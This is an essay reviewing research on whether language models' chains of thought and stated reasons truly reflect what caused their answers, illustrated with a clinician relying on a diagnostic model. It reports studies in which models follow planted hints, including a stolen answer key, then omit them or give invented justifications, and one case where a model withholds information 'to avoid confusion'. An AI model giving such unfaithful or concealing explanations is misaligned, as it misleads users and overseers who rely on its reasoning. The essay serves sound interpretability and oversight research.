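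If a witness claimed to have seen a toaster, we might ask about the light, where she was standing and what else was on the table. The patch fools the system in different lighting, from different camera angles and among different objects, so the answers to those questions would be reassuring. Nobody would think to ask about a colourful sticker, because stickers don't make people see toasters. If the system could also explain itself, it might mention a chrome casing and two slots, and a listener would have no sensible objection.

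After Brown and colleagues published their result, it made sense to ask about stickers, and developers could take the weakness into account. People can enlarge the context they share with a system by deliberately attacking it and telling one another what they find. But that context grows one discovered failure at a time, whereas people already have a lifetime's knowledge of how other people go wrong.

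### Working that reads like ours

The doctor can read a chain of thought and challenge any step that looks doubtful, which seems to offer a way round these difficulties, but she has to be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested whether the text shows this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

A model's working on a geometry problem contains two sentences about whether it has made a mistake, and they look equally important. The first, about the set-up of the problem, makes no difference to the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. The second, about the coordinates of one point, leads to a wrong sign and raises that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

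To measure importance, they borrowed a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a system for good results. Let s be the problem together with all the working so far, and a the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability once it has also written a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

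A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Nobody can read these probabilities off the model, so Du and colleagues estimated them by having the model continue 50 times from each point in its working. They counted a step as consequential if it was at least 95 per cent likely to have changed the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction. They looked for lasting shifts in the whole series of estimates, because testing hundreds of steps one at a time would have produced many false alarms.

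The models were three small versions of Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times with its extended "thinking" mode off, and the smallest also answered some of them with it on. For the smallest model, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential with thinking off, and the share was even lower with it on. In correct solutions, the steps that mattered most often were expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. In incorrect solutions, it was most often the step where the model wrote down the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up the answer at the end. When Du and colleagues gave the thinking model moral dilemmas, 58 per cent of its responses had at least one consequential step, but only 15 per cent did when the prompt included a planted hint.

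A step with no advantage may still have been necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any starting point. The model needs each sub-result, but writing it down doesn't change the odds of success, because the model was always going to write it or something equivalent. The same caution applies to their finding that thinking mode helps mainly by giving the model a good chance of success from the outset. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But they estimated that chance from continuations that include the working, so a model that needs the working and reliably produces it could also have a high chance at the start.

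For the comparison with judged importance, they asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to read solutions by the smallest Qwen3 model and rate each step's advantage between −1 and 1. They measured how well the ratings ranked consequential steps above others, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.02. Since the 50 continuations give only estimates, even a perfect judge would score below 1, so they calculated a realistic ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half. The best judge scored a ninth of the ceiling on problems from the main datasets and a sixth on a separate dataset.

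They then trained the same four models specifically for the task. On new problems from the datasets used in training, these critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with a wrong final answer, about half of a ceiling of roughly 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with a right answer, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. The gap was similar for the steps that the better critics ranked in the top half per cent. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55 to 60 per cent of these steps were consequential, close to the best achievable figure, compared with only 8 to 16 per cent in solutions with a right answer, where the ceiling was 72 per cent. Larger critics did hardly any better than small ones.

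Some of the success with wrong answers may take little skill, because a critic can do well by always picking the line that states the answer. The judges were also programs, and the models they judged were small and mostly doing mathematics, so a doctor reading a large model's medical reasoning might do better or worse. But if she did no better than the trained critics on right answers, at least 84 of every 100 steps she picked as decisive would have made little difference, and the model could reach the same conclusion even after she refuted one of them.

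Reinforcement learning can make the text hard to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers, mixed languages in its working and was often difficult to follow. The reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the working. For R1, the successor, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance. When the working is unreadable, the doctor can at least see that she doesn't understand it, but she has no such warning when the sentences are in good English and do something other than what they appear to do.

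Levy and colleagues (2025), whom Du and colleagues cite, suggest that a chain of thought is best seen as an "externalized computational state" and not as communication. On this view, it is more like the small digits that someone writes above a column of figures when adding, which store an intermediate result for the next stage whether or not an onlooker reads them correctly. Stored computation can still be readable, as those digits are to anyone who learned the same method. Du and colleagues also mention research in which models' reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to do the task. But if Levy and colleagues are right, the doctor can't assume that a step means what it would mean in a colleague's notes, because the model didn't write it to inform her.

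### Whether someone has to understand the system

Scientists depend on work they can't check themselves, and many philosophers think this is possible only because scientists trust one another. Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view. It distinguishes trust from reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays the scientists who trusted her, while a broken microscope only disappoints those who relied on it. On this view, scientists may still use instruments they don't understand if someone else understands them and is accountable for them. They are then trusting that person, as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers.

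Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI breaks this chain. A biologist who relies on such a system can't pass her questions to someone who fully understands it, because no one does. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices built into it, so she relies on it blindly in a way that the necessary trust view does not allow.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI in science is not opaque, and that simple models often perform as well as complicated ones. His main objection is to Koskinen's view that an agent can take responsibility for a system only if they understand everything relevant about how it reaches its outputs. Peters thinks it is enough that the agent can design, monitor and control the system so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Parents don't understand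 the computations in a three-year-old's brain, but they are commonly liable for the damage he does. Researchers are not transparent to themselves either, and the reasons they publish may be rationalisations. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, including the researcher. He adds that saying nobody can answer for an opaque system would excuse its developers too easily.

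Peters is right about responsibility, and his argument shows that a hospital can be accountable for an opaque diagnostic system. But being accountable for what a system does is different from being able to vouch for what it says about itself. Parents can pay for a window their three-year-old son broke without knowing whether he is telling the truth about why he threw the stone, though they may have a good idea because they were once that age themselves.

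Peters also argues that science copes with opaque researchers through outside checks, such as peer review, replication and reporting guidelines, and that developers and auditors can apply similar checks to AI. This is persuasive for outputs that people can test independently, but scientific communities designed many of these checks with human failings in mind. A reviewer looks for a missing control group or a suspiciously neat result because she knows how researchers deceive themselves and others. Checks on a model need to target the ways models fail, and Peters accepts that the present constraints and auditing bodies may not yet match those for scientists. He adds that researchers, unlike current explanation systems, can bring their future thinking into line with the explanations they have given, though he thinks developers can make that adjustment for the system.

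### Skills that experts can't state

Peters's comparison suggests a broader defence of opaque systems. People recognise faces without knowing which cues they use, and we still believe them. Lewis counts this, like the chicken-sexer's ability, as knowledge without justification. Brandom's pottery expert is a similar case. If a model's answers are as good as these people's, it would be unfair to reject them just because nobody can state the cues.

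That works for the answers but helps less with the reasons, because the pottery expert doesn't claim to have any. A model in her position usually gives a reason and, unlike giving no reason, an invented one misleads people.

The comparison with experts also leaves out how much their colleagues know about them. An archaeologist can guess that an expert colleague will do worse in poor light, with very worn fragments or with a good forgery, because he relies on sight too. He can therefore raise sensible doubts about her skill even though neither of them can describe it. When the skill depends on a faint relation between heartbeats, or on whatever makes a model classify a patch as a toaster, nobody has a comparable basis for guessing where it will fail.

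### When a track record can stand in for shared background

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on opaque computer simulations if they can show that the results are consistently reliable. The evidence they list includes tests against known results, checks that small changes don't disrupt the output, a history of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes how scientists use AI, but she objects that it replaces trust with reliance.

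Reliance may be enough for the doctor. Suppose testers check a model's stated reasons for 300 patients drawn at random from her clinic and find no false ones. If the true rate of false explanations were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that at most about one explanation in a hundred is false. They don't need to share the model's concepts or imagine how it might go wrong. They do need some way to find out what really decided each answer, and they might miss the real cause if it is a feature nobody has named.

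Lewis would not say that such figures give the doctor knowledge. He denies that anyone knows their lottery ticket will lose, however good the odds, because it resembles the ticket that will win. Likewise, if one explanation in a hundred is false and reads like the rest, the doctor can't properly ignore the possibility that the one in front of her is false. But Lewis also says that what matters to jurors is how strongly to believe something and how to vote, not whether they can truly claim to know. A doctor deciding on treatment can take the same view.

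The calculation assumes that the next patient is like the 300. Lewis allows people to presume that a sample is representative, though this presumption is easily overturned. People judge representativeness by features they can name, such as age, sex and diagnosis, but the model may sort patients by something else. A new patient can then resemble the tested ones in everything a doctor would record and still be a new kind of case for the model. Conversely, a patient who looks unusual to the doctor may be routine for the model.

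The 300 tests included no patients with pacemakers, and now the clinic has its first. Any cardiologist knows that a pacemaker changes the shape of the trace and can make the ST segment misleading. If a colleague said he had gone by the ST segment, the doctor would ask whether he had allowed for the pacemaker, and she would recognize a good answer. She can ask the model the same question, and it will probably explain correctly how pacemakers affect ST segments. But if it was using the timing of the beats, which a pacemaker also controls, she asked about the wrong part of the trace, and she can't tell from the 300 tests whether the model's explanation is true this time.

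## Experiments that compare stated reasons with behaviour

To find out how often a model's explanations are true, testers need to know what caused its answers, so they can supply a cause themselves. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Alternatively, they can test whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions, which doesn't require knowing the cause.

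### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the planted-hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models reasoning problems with an irrelevant hint that favoured one answer, such as an opinion credited to an authority or worked examples in which the position of the answers followed a pattern. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints shifted the models' answers but were never mentioned in the chains of thought.

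Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not a sign of full disclosure. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

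Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the parameters. The test used 300 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed this answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others placed it in a tag that looked like part of the dataset, described it as the automated grader's expected answer, or presented it as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text.

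Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases with the five hints that added text. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and it found that 69.7 per cent did. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters each were almost 25 points apart.

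Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases and the grader's expected answer in 78 per cent, but the professor's opinion in 54 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 36 per cent. Young suggests that training may have taught models to comment on anything that resembles cheating, and that admitting deference conflicts with training that encourages independent reasoning. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

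Chance may also have contributed, since any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, and some of the new answers will match the hint by luck. There were 186 switches to the wrong answer after it was moved to position A, the weakest of the hints. If any change to the prompt would produce roughly that many, luck accounts for about 29 per cent of the 650 switches that followed the "earlier answer" hint, but only about 6 per cent of the 3,232 that followed the stolen answer key. A model that switched by luck leaves nothing out by not mentioning the hint, so the figure of 36 per cent may be too harsh.

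All of these rates cover only cases in which the hint worked, so a model that mentioned the professor every time, whether or not it followed him, would score 100 per cent. Its explanations would help the doctor very little, like those of the invented model that cited age for most patients, because she also needs to know how often a model mentions an influence that had no effect. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a comparison that accounted for such false positives, in which reasoning models were still significantly better than other models at mentioning planted cues.

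All the hints were also bad advice, whereas many influences on a diagnosis are useful. Cornish and Rogers (2025), whom Young cites, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a model may be least likely to mention influences that usually improve its answers, such as a patient's age.

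### What counts as an acknowledgement

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of hints in the experiment by Chen and colleagues and 75 per cent in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company serving the model may have updated it, but the experiments also judged acknowledgements differently. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) on the same 10,276 cases to test how much the judging matters.

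The simplest classifier searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of cases. When a panel of three language models also voted on the cases where no pattern matched, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. Used alone, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7 per cent already mentioned.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and adds that it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason.

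Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's is more relevant to someone who wants to know the model's reasons. The model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint, so if the hint caused the switch, an explanation that attributes the new answer to the chemistry is false, even though it mentions the professor. The mention is still a useful warning, because a reader who notices it can leave out the professor and ask the question again.

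The choice of classifier matters much more for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by word search plus panel | Acknowledged, by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tag in the dataset | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

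For the professor's opinion, the two classifiers gave the same verdict in 56.5 per cent of cases, which is hardly better than chance. If each had handed out its verdicts at random in the proportions shown, they would have agreed this often:

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537

A standard measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

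A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Sonnet rejected 883 cases that the other classifier accepted, and accepted only 2 that the other classifier rejected.

The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the word search and panel, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 per cent. A hospital looking for the model with the most honest working could therefore choose differently depending on the classifier. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the results don't show which classifier agrees best with careful human readers.

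### What reaches the user

A model's mention of a hint in its working doesn't help a user who reads only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, separately searched the working and the final answers in 10,506 cases from the same experiment for words connected with each hint. Such words appeared only in the working in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its working in 94.7 per cent of its cases, compared with 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

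The largest gaps don't necessarily show that the models were hiding something, because those models' final answers were usually a single letter. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that A was correct because the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, but then noted that the answer key gave C and answered "C". The prompt had asked for exactly one answer, so the reply followed its instructions and gave no reasons. Nobody then asked the model why it had chosen C, so cases like this don't show whether a model would have mentioned the answer key.

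Other answers were worse because they gave invented reasons. One question concerned diabetic patients and urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to D. DeepSeek-R1's working included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported B. Its final answer was D, with the explanation that diabetics produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter. That explanation appeared nowhere in the working. A doctor who read only the answer would have seen a detailed medical reason for a choice that the model had made because of the hint. Young read more than 60 cases closely but doesn't count how many contained an invented reason like this.

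In another case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its working that it would not say that D was false "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as evidence of deliberate concealment, though a writer leaving out a complication for clarity might write the same thing.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the search was crude. Young points out that it misses paraphrases. It can also count words unrelated to the hint, since the list for the "earlier answer" hint includes "consistent" and the list for the dataset tag includes "source". Accidental matches were much more likely in the working than in the answer, because the working was typically thousands of tokens long and the answer was often one letter.

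### When a model needs its working

A model can copy a letter from a hint without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its working and still give the same answer. Other tasks may require the model to write out its working, and researchers can test for this by interfering with what it writes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded passages, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its working, it didn't need that half to reach the answer. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on the altered step. Young reports that they found the working's influence on the answer varied considerably between tasks. Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model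 itself, making it unlearn particular reasoning steps, and checked whether its prediction changed.

These differences between tasks support a reply to the planted-hint results. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that working can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young thinks the new data support this. Their position also fits the research that Du and colleagues mention, in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the task required it.

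Suppose the hint gives the answer's position in the list only as the remainder when one long number is divided by another. A model that can't do the division without writing it out must include it in its working to use the hint, and anyone who reads the working will see it. Similarly, if an agent can't carry out a complicated plan without writing down its stages, a reader has a good chance of noticing the plan.

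A model that leaves a professor's opinion out of its stated reasons couldn't necessarily leave out every other influence. But most of the influences a doctor is likely to ask about, such as a patient's age or postcode, are simple. They can change a model's answer from "no" to "yes" without any written calculation, so the planted-hint results still apply to them.

Mayne and colleagues doubt that the reply will remain useful, because as models improve, they can do more of their reasoning in a single pass of computation, without writing it down. They conclude that explanations need to be accurate whether or not the answer depended on them, and they designed a test that applies in both cases.

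### Predicting a model from its explanations

Another weakness of planted hints is that the most capable models have largely stopped following them. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The open-weight models in Young's experiment still followed 20 to 45 per cent of hints, depending on the model. If a model ignores every hint, the test has no cases to score, even though the model's explanations of ordinary answers may be no more accurate than before.

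Mayne and colleagues test whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its behaviour, without using hints. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer sees the question and the answer, but not the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question. The observer then predicts again with the explanation. The model's answer to the altered question shows whether each prediction was right.

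They applied this to 18 models, using 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about car accidents. Editing a profile at random can produce a medically implausible patient, so for the medical and business questions they used other real records that differed in at most two features. The observers were five language models.

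If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (Acc with explanation − Acc without explanation) / (1 − Acc without explanation)

The top of the fraction is the improvement, and the bottom is the most that the observers could have improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 provides an example. The observers predicted its answers correctly 72.50 per cent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 per cent of the time with them:

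NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

In 1,000 predictions, they would make 275 mistakes without the explanations and about 180 with them, a reduction of about 35 per cent. This is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

All 18 models had a positive score, from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to about 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Very small models did badly, but among the commercial systems, scores showed no clear trend with size beyond a modest size. Longer reasoning made little difference. The Qwen 3 models' explanations for users, which averaged 135 words, helped the observers more than their chains of thought, which averaged 722.

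Randomness in the models' answers limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer repeatedly and estimated that a perfect observer would score about 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 36 and 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

Some of the gain came from observers making fewer wrong predictions that the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, observers without the explanation made this mistake between 17 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, they made it between 12 and 20 per cent of the time. An explanation could prevent some of these mistakes just by making the answer sound well supported, whatever the model's actual reason for it. The best observer, Gemini 3 Flash, gained less than the others. Its accuracy rose from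 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, an NSG of about 23 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the weakest observer. The score therefore depends on who reads the explanation, and a doctor who already knows how the model tends to answer might learn less from its explanations than these observers did.

### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can improve observers' predictions on average even if some of them mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it, which happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Their summary uses the stronger word "egregious". The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, since the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without them.

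In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to choose to continue both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way.

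The moral dilemmas had by far the lowest scores, averaging 6 per cent compared with 43 per cent for diabetes. Some models had negative scores on them, meaning that the observers did better without the explanations. Gemma 3 12B scored minus 30 per cent.

However, the income questions don't fit the pattern we would expect if models were hiding their use of sensitive characteristics. Changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. In the breast cancer questions, highly misleading explanations were most common when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy, though the degree of malignancy had more effect on the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features relevant to the task. A doctor may therefore need to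 be as careful with an explanation that cites ordinary clinical facts as with one that denies using a patient's race.

### Whether another model could explain the answer as well

An explanation might help observers predict a model's answers simply because it contains sensible medical reasoning. If most competent models judge heart patients in similar ways, an explanation of why a 65-year-old man is at risk will help observers predict any of those models' answers. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question.

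The model's own explanation was a better guide to its behaviour than the replacement in all five families, even when a stronger model wrote the replacement. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. It was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0 and 33.2 per cent.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time there, while Sonnet's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. Given an altered record in which the employee had been there longer and had more education, GPT-5.2 predicted that the employee would stay. All five observers predicted this change correctly after reading GPT-5.2's own explanation, but none did after reading Sonnet's.

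Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn things about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data could not. But the replacements produced 88 to 95 per cent of the observers' gain, so most of it required no special knowledge of the model.

The comparison also doesn't quite test what an outsider could learn. The replacement was the other model's explanation of its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's. That model hadn't seen how GPT-5.2 answered other questions. A fairer comparison would have used an outsider who had studied a few thousand of GPT-5.2's answers. That outsider might have noticed that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to time in the job, and might have explained the prediction just as well.

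Even a real advantage might not come from introspection. A reasoning model can read its own working, although the Gemma models, which have none, also showed a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training. Or a model may name what it considers good reasons, as people do on Keeling's account. These reasons would often be the factors it had used, since the same parameters shape both its predictions and its opinions about employment.

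### The smallest change that would alter the answer

Asking models what would have changed their judgements gives a less favourable result. If a model judges a man with a blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk, a doctor might ask what reading would have made it judge the risk to be low. The answer is a claim about what would have happened had the facts been different, much like Nozick's condition. Mayne and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that tested such claims with seven models and three datasets.

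The experimenters first collected each model's answers for every record in a dataset, so they knew where its answers changed. Then they asked the model to alter a record so that its answer would change, and gave it the altered record in a fresh conversation. A good reply had to be valid, meaning that the answer did change, and minimal, meaning that no smaller alteration would have worked. If the model's answer changes at a reading of 110, 80 is a valid reply, but it gives little information about where the limit lies.

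When the experimenters asked for any change that would alter the model's answer, nearly all the changes worked, but most were much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little, and their answers stayed the same. The few changes that did work were close to minimal. The strongest models did only slightly better than weaker ones. The models didn't try to predict in their written reasoning how they would answer the altered record, and telling them to do so hardly helped.

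A model's explanations can help an observer predict its answers even when the model can't say where those answers change, because good predictions don't require knowing the exact limit. Suppose a model calls the risk high for every blood pressure reading above 110, and explains a "high" for a man at 135 by saying that his blood pressure is raised. An observer who reads this will probably predict correctly that the model would call the risk low for a similar man at 95 and high for one at 150. Asked for the smallest change that would alter its answer, the same model might suggest lowering the reading to 125, which would still be rated high. The explanation identified the right feature and direction, but not the limit.

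The two tests also demand very different degrees of precision. Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into broad categories, such as "between 40 and 50 years old", and the observer had to choose between two answers. Even without explanations, observers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and the explanations removed at most about a third of their mistakes. That leaves plenty of room for models to be badly wrong about their limits. (The experiments also used different models, so some of the contrast may be due to that.)

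A doctor can therefore make some use of a model's statement that it relied on blood pressure, but she shouldn't trust its statement that a reading of 125 would have changed its answer. If she acted on that statement and lowered the man's blood pressure to 125, the model would still judge him to be at high risk. She would do better to enter 125 in a fresh conversation and see whether the answer changes.

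### Prediction without grounding

Suppose a hospital trains a separate program on a million of the model's past diagnoses until the program can predict the next one almost perfectly, then has it write the explanations. These would help observers a great deal, and their NSG might approach 100 per cent. But the program would have no connection to the computation behind any particular diagnosis. If a fault led the model to diagnose one patient from his postcode, the program would still describe the model's usual pattern of diagnosis.

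Much the same is true of a model that gives age as its reason by default, since its stated reasons can predict its answers well as long as most of those answers depend on age.

A grounded report may also be of little use for prediction. If the model in the earlier example accurately reported that it relied on a faint pattern in the timing of the heartbeats, an observer who couldn't find that pattern in other traces would be no better at predicting the model's answers.

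Experiments with planted hints leave the same question open. When a model writes that it chose B because the professor recommended it, the hint may have caused both the choice and the report. But anyone who saw the professor's opinion in the prompt and then the answer might guess that one had led to the other. Removing the hint would remove both the cause and the clue, so, as with the patient's age, testers need to change the model instead of the prompt.

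## Experiments that look inside the model or train it to report

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers the previous one computed and passes on new ones, called activations. Researchers can record these activations, or alter them and see whether the model's answers and explanations change together.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two computations ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its exact last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15, the sum must be 95. But when someone asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

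Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples. Its explanation is a good justification, because carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe the method the model used.

The doctor's question about age is easier than this one because it is about which facts the model used, not how it combined them. A model that misdescribes how it adds would still be right that its answer depended on the 36 and the 59. Likewise, a model might be unable to describe how it combines a patient's age with his other results and still correctly report that age made the difference. The addition case shows that a model can be wrong about its steps, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about which facts it used.

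Anthropic also looked inside the model while it wrote out its working. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it had taken the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its activations. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model worked backwards from it and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer, and different suggestions produced different steps.

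These are single examples, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so a calculation it didn't detect may still have happened. It took a person several hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. A doctor couldn't check each of a model's diagnoses this way, but researchers can use the method to find out what kinds of mistakes a model makes when it describes its own reasoning.

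### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider

Mayne and colleagues compared a model's explanations with those of another model, but the other model had not been trained on the first one's behaviour. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), models trained to predict themselves did better than models trained to predict others.

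This is some evidence of privileged access, but that access may not extend to the model's reasons. If the doctor asks a model how it would diagnose a man of 45 with certain results, it could process the profile much as it would for a real diagnosis and report the outcome without knowing what led to it. The second model has to imitate that processing. Similarly, a person can find out whether she would laugh at a joke by reading it and still not know what makes it funny.

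A model might also have an advantage simply because it resembles itself. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language. Each model's reports fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but similarity between models explained most of the difference. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital can often guess each other's diagnoses by considering what they would say. A model is its own closest match, so it will do well at this sort of guessing without observing anything inside itself.

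*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second study by Song and colleagues, which revisited the claim that a model can infer its own temperature, or degree of randomness. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and one that had written a factual sentence generally reported a low one. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as accurately, so the first model was relying on its text, which any other reader could also do.

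Based on this result, Aoki and colleagues propose a strict definition of privileged access. A model has privileged access to something only if an outsider who sees all its inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out, and the model can because its internal states contain it. They used the definition to test whether models can control their internal states. Each model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each turn, without being told what the score measured. A program scored the model's activations, for instance on how positive they were about the sentence. Since the sentence never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations.

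The experiment tested four models on sentences from three datasets. For sentiment, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. The feedback had a statistically significant effect in some comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. A model could fail this test and still report its states accurately, because the test measures whether it can control them. The experiment does show how much easier it is to find apparent self-knowledge when a model can infer the answer from the text.

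### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tested whether a model could report a change made directly to its activations, which it couldn't learn about from the prompt. In some trials he added the pattern of activity characteristic of a concept, such as "all caps", and in others he added nothing. He told the model beforehand that someone might inject thoughts in this way, and asked whether it noticed one.

In a minority of trials, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it detected an injected concept and correctly named it. Some other models did so less often. The timing matters because the model reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept. If it had already started writing about capital letters, for example, it could have noticed the odd subject in its own text. But Lindsey doesn't take everything in these reports as true. For example, the model also described an injected thought as overly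 intense, which may have been an embellishment that the question encouraged.

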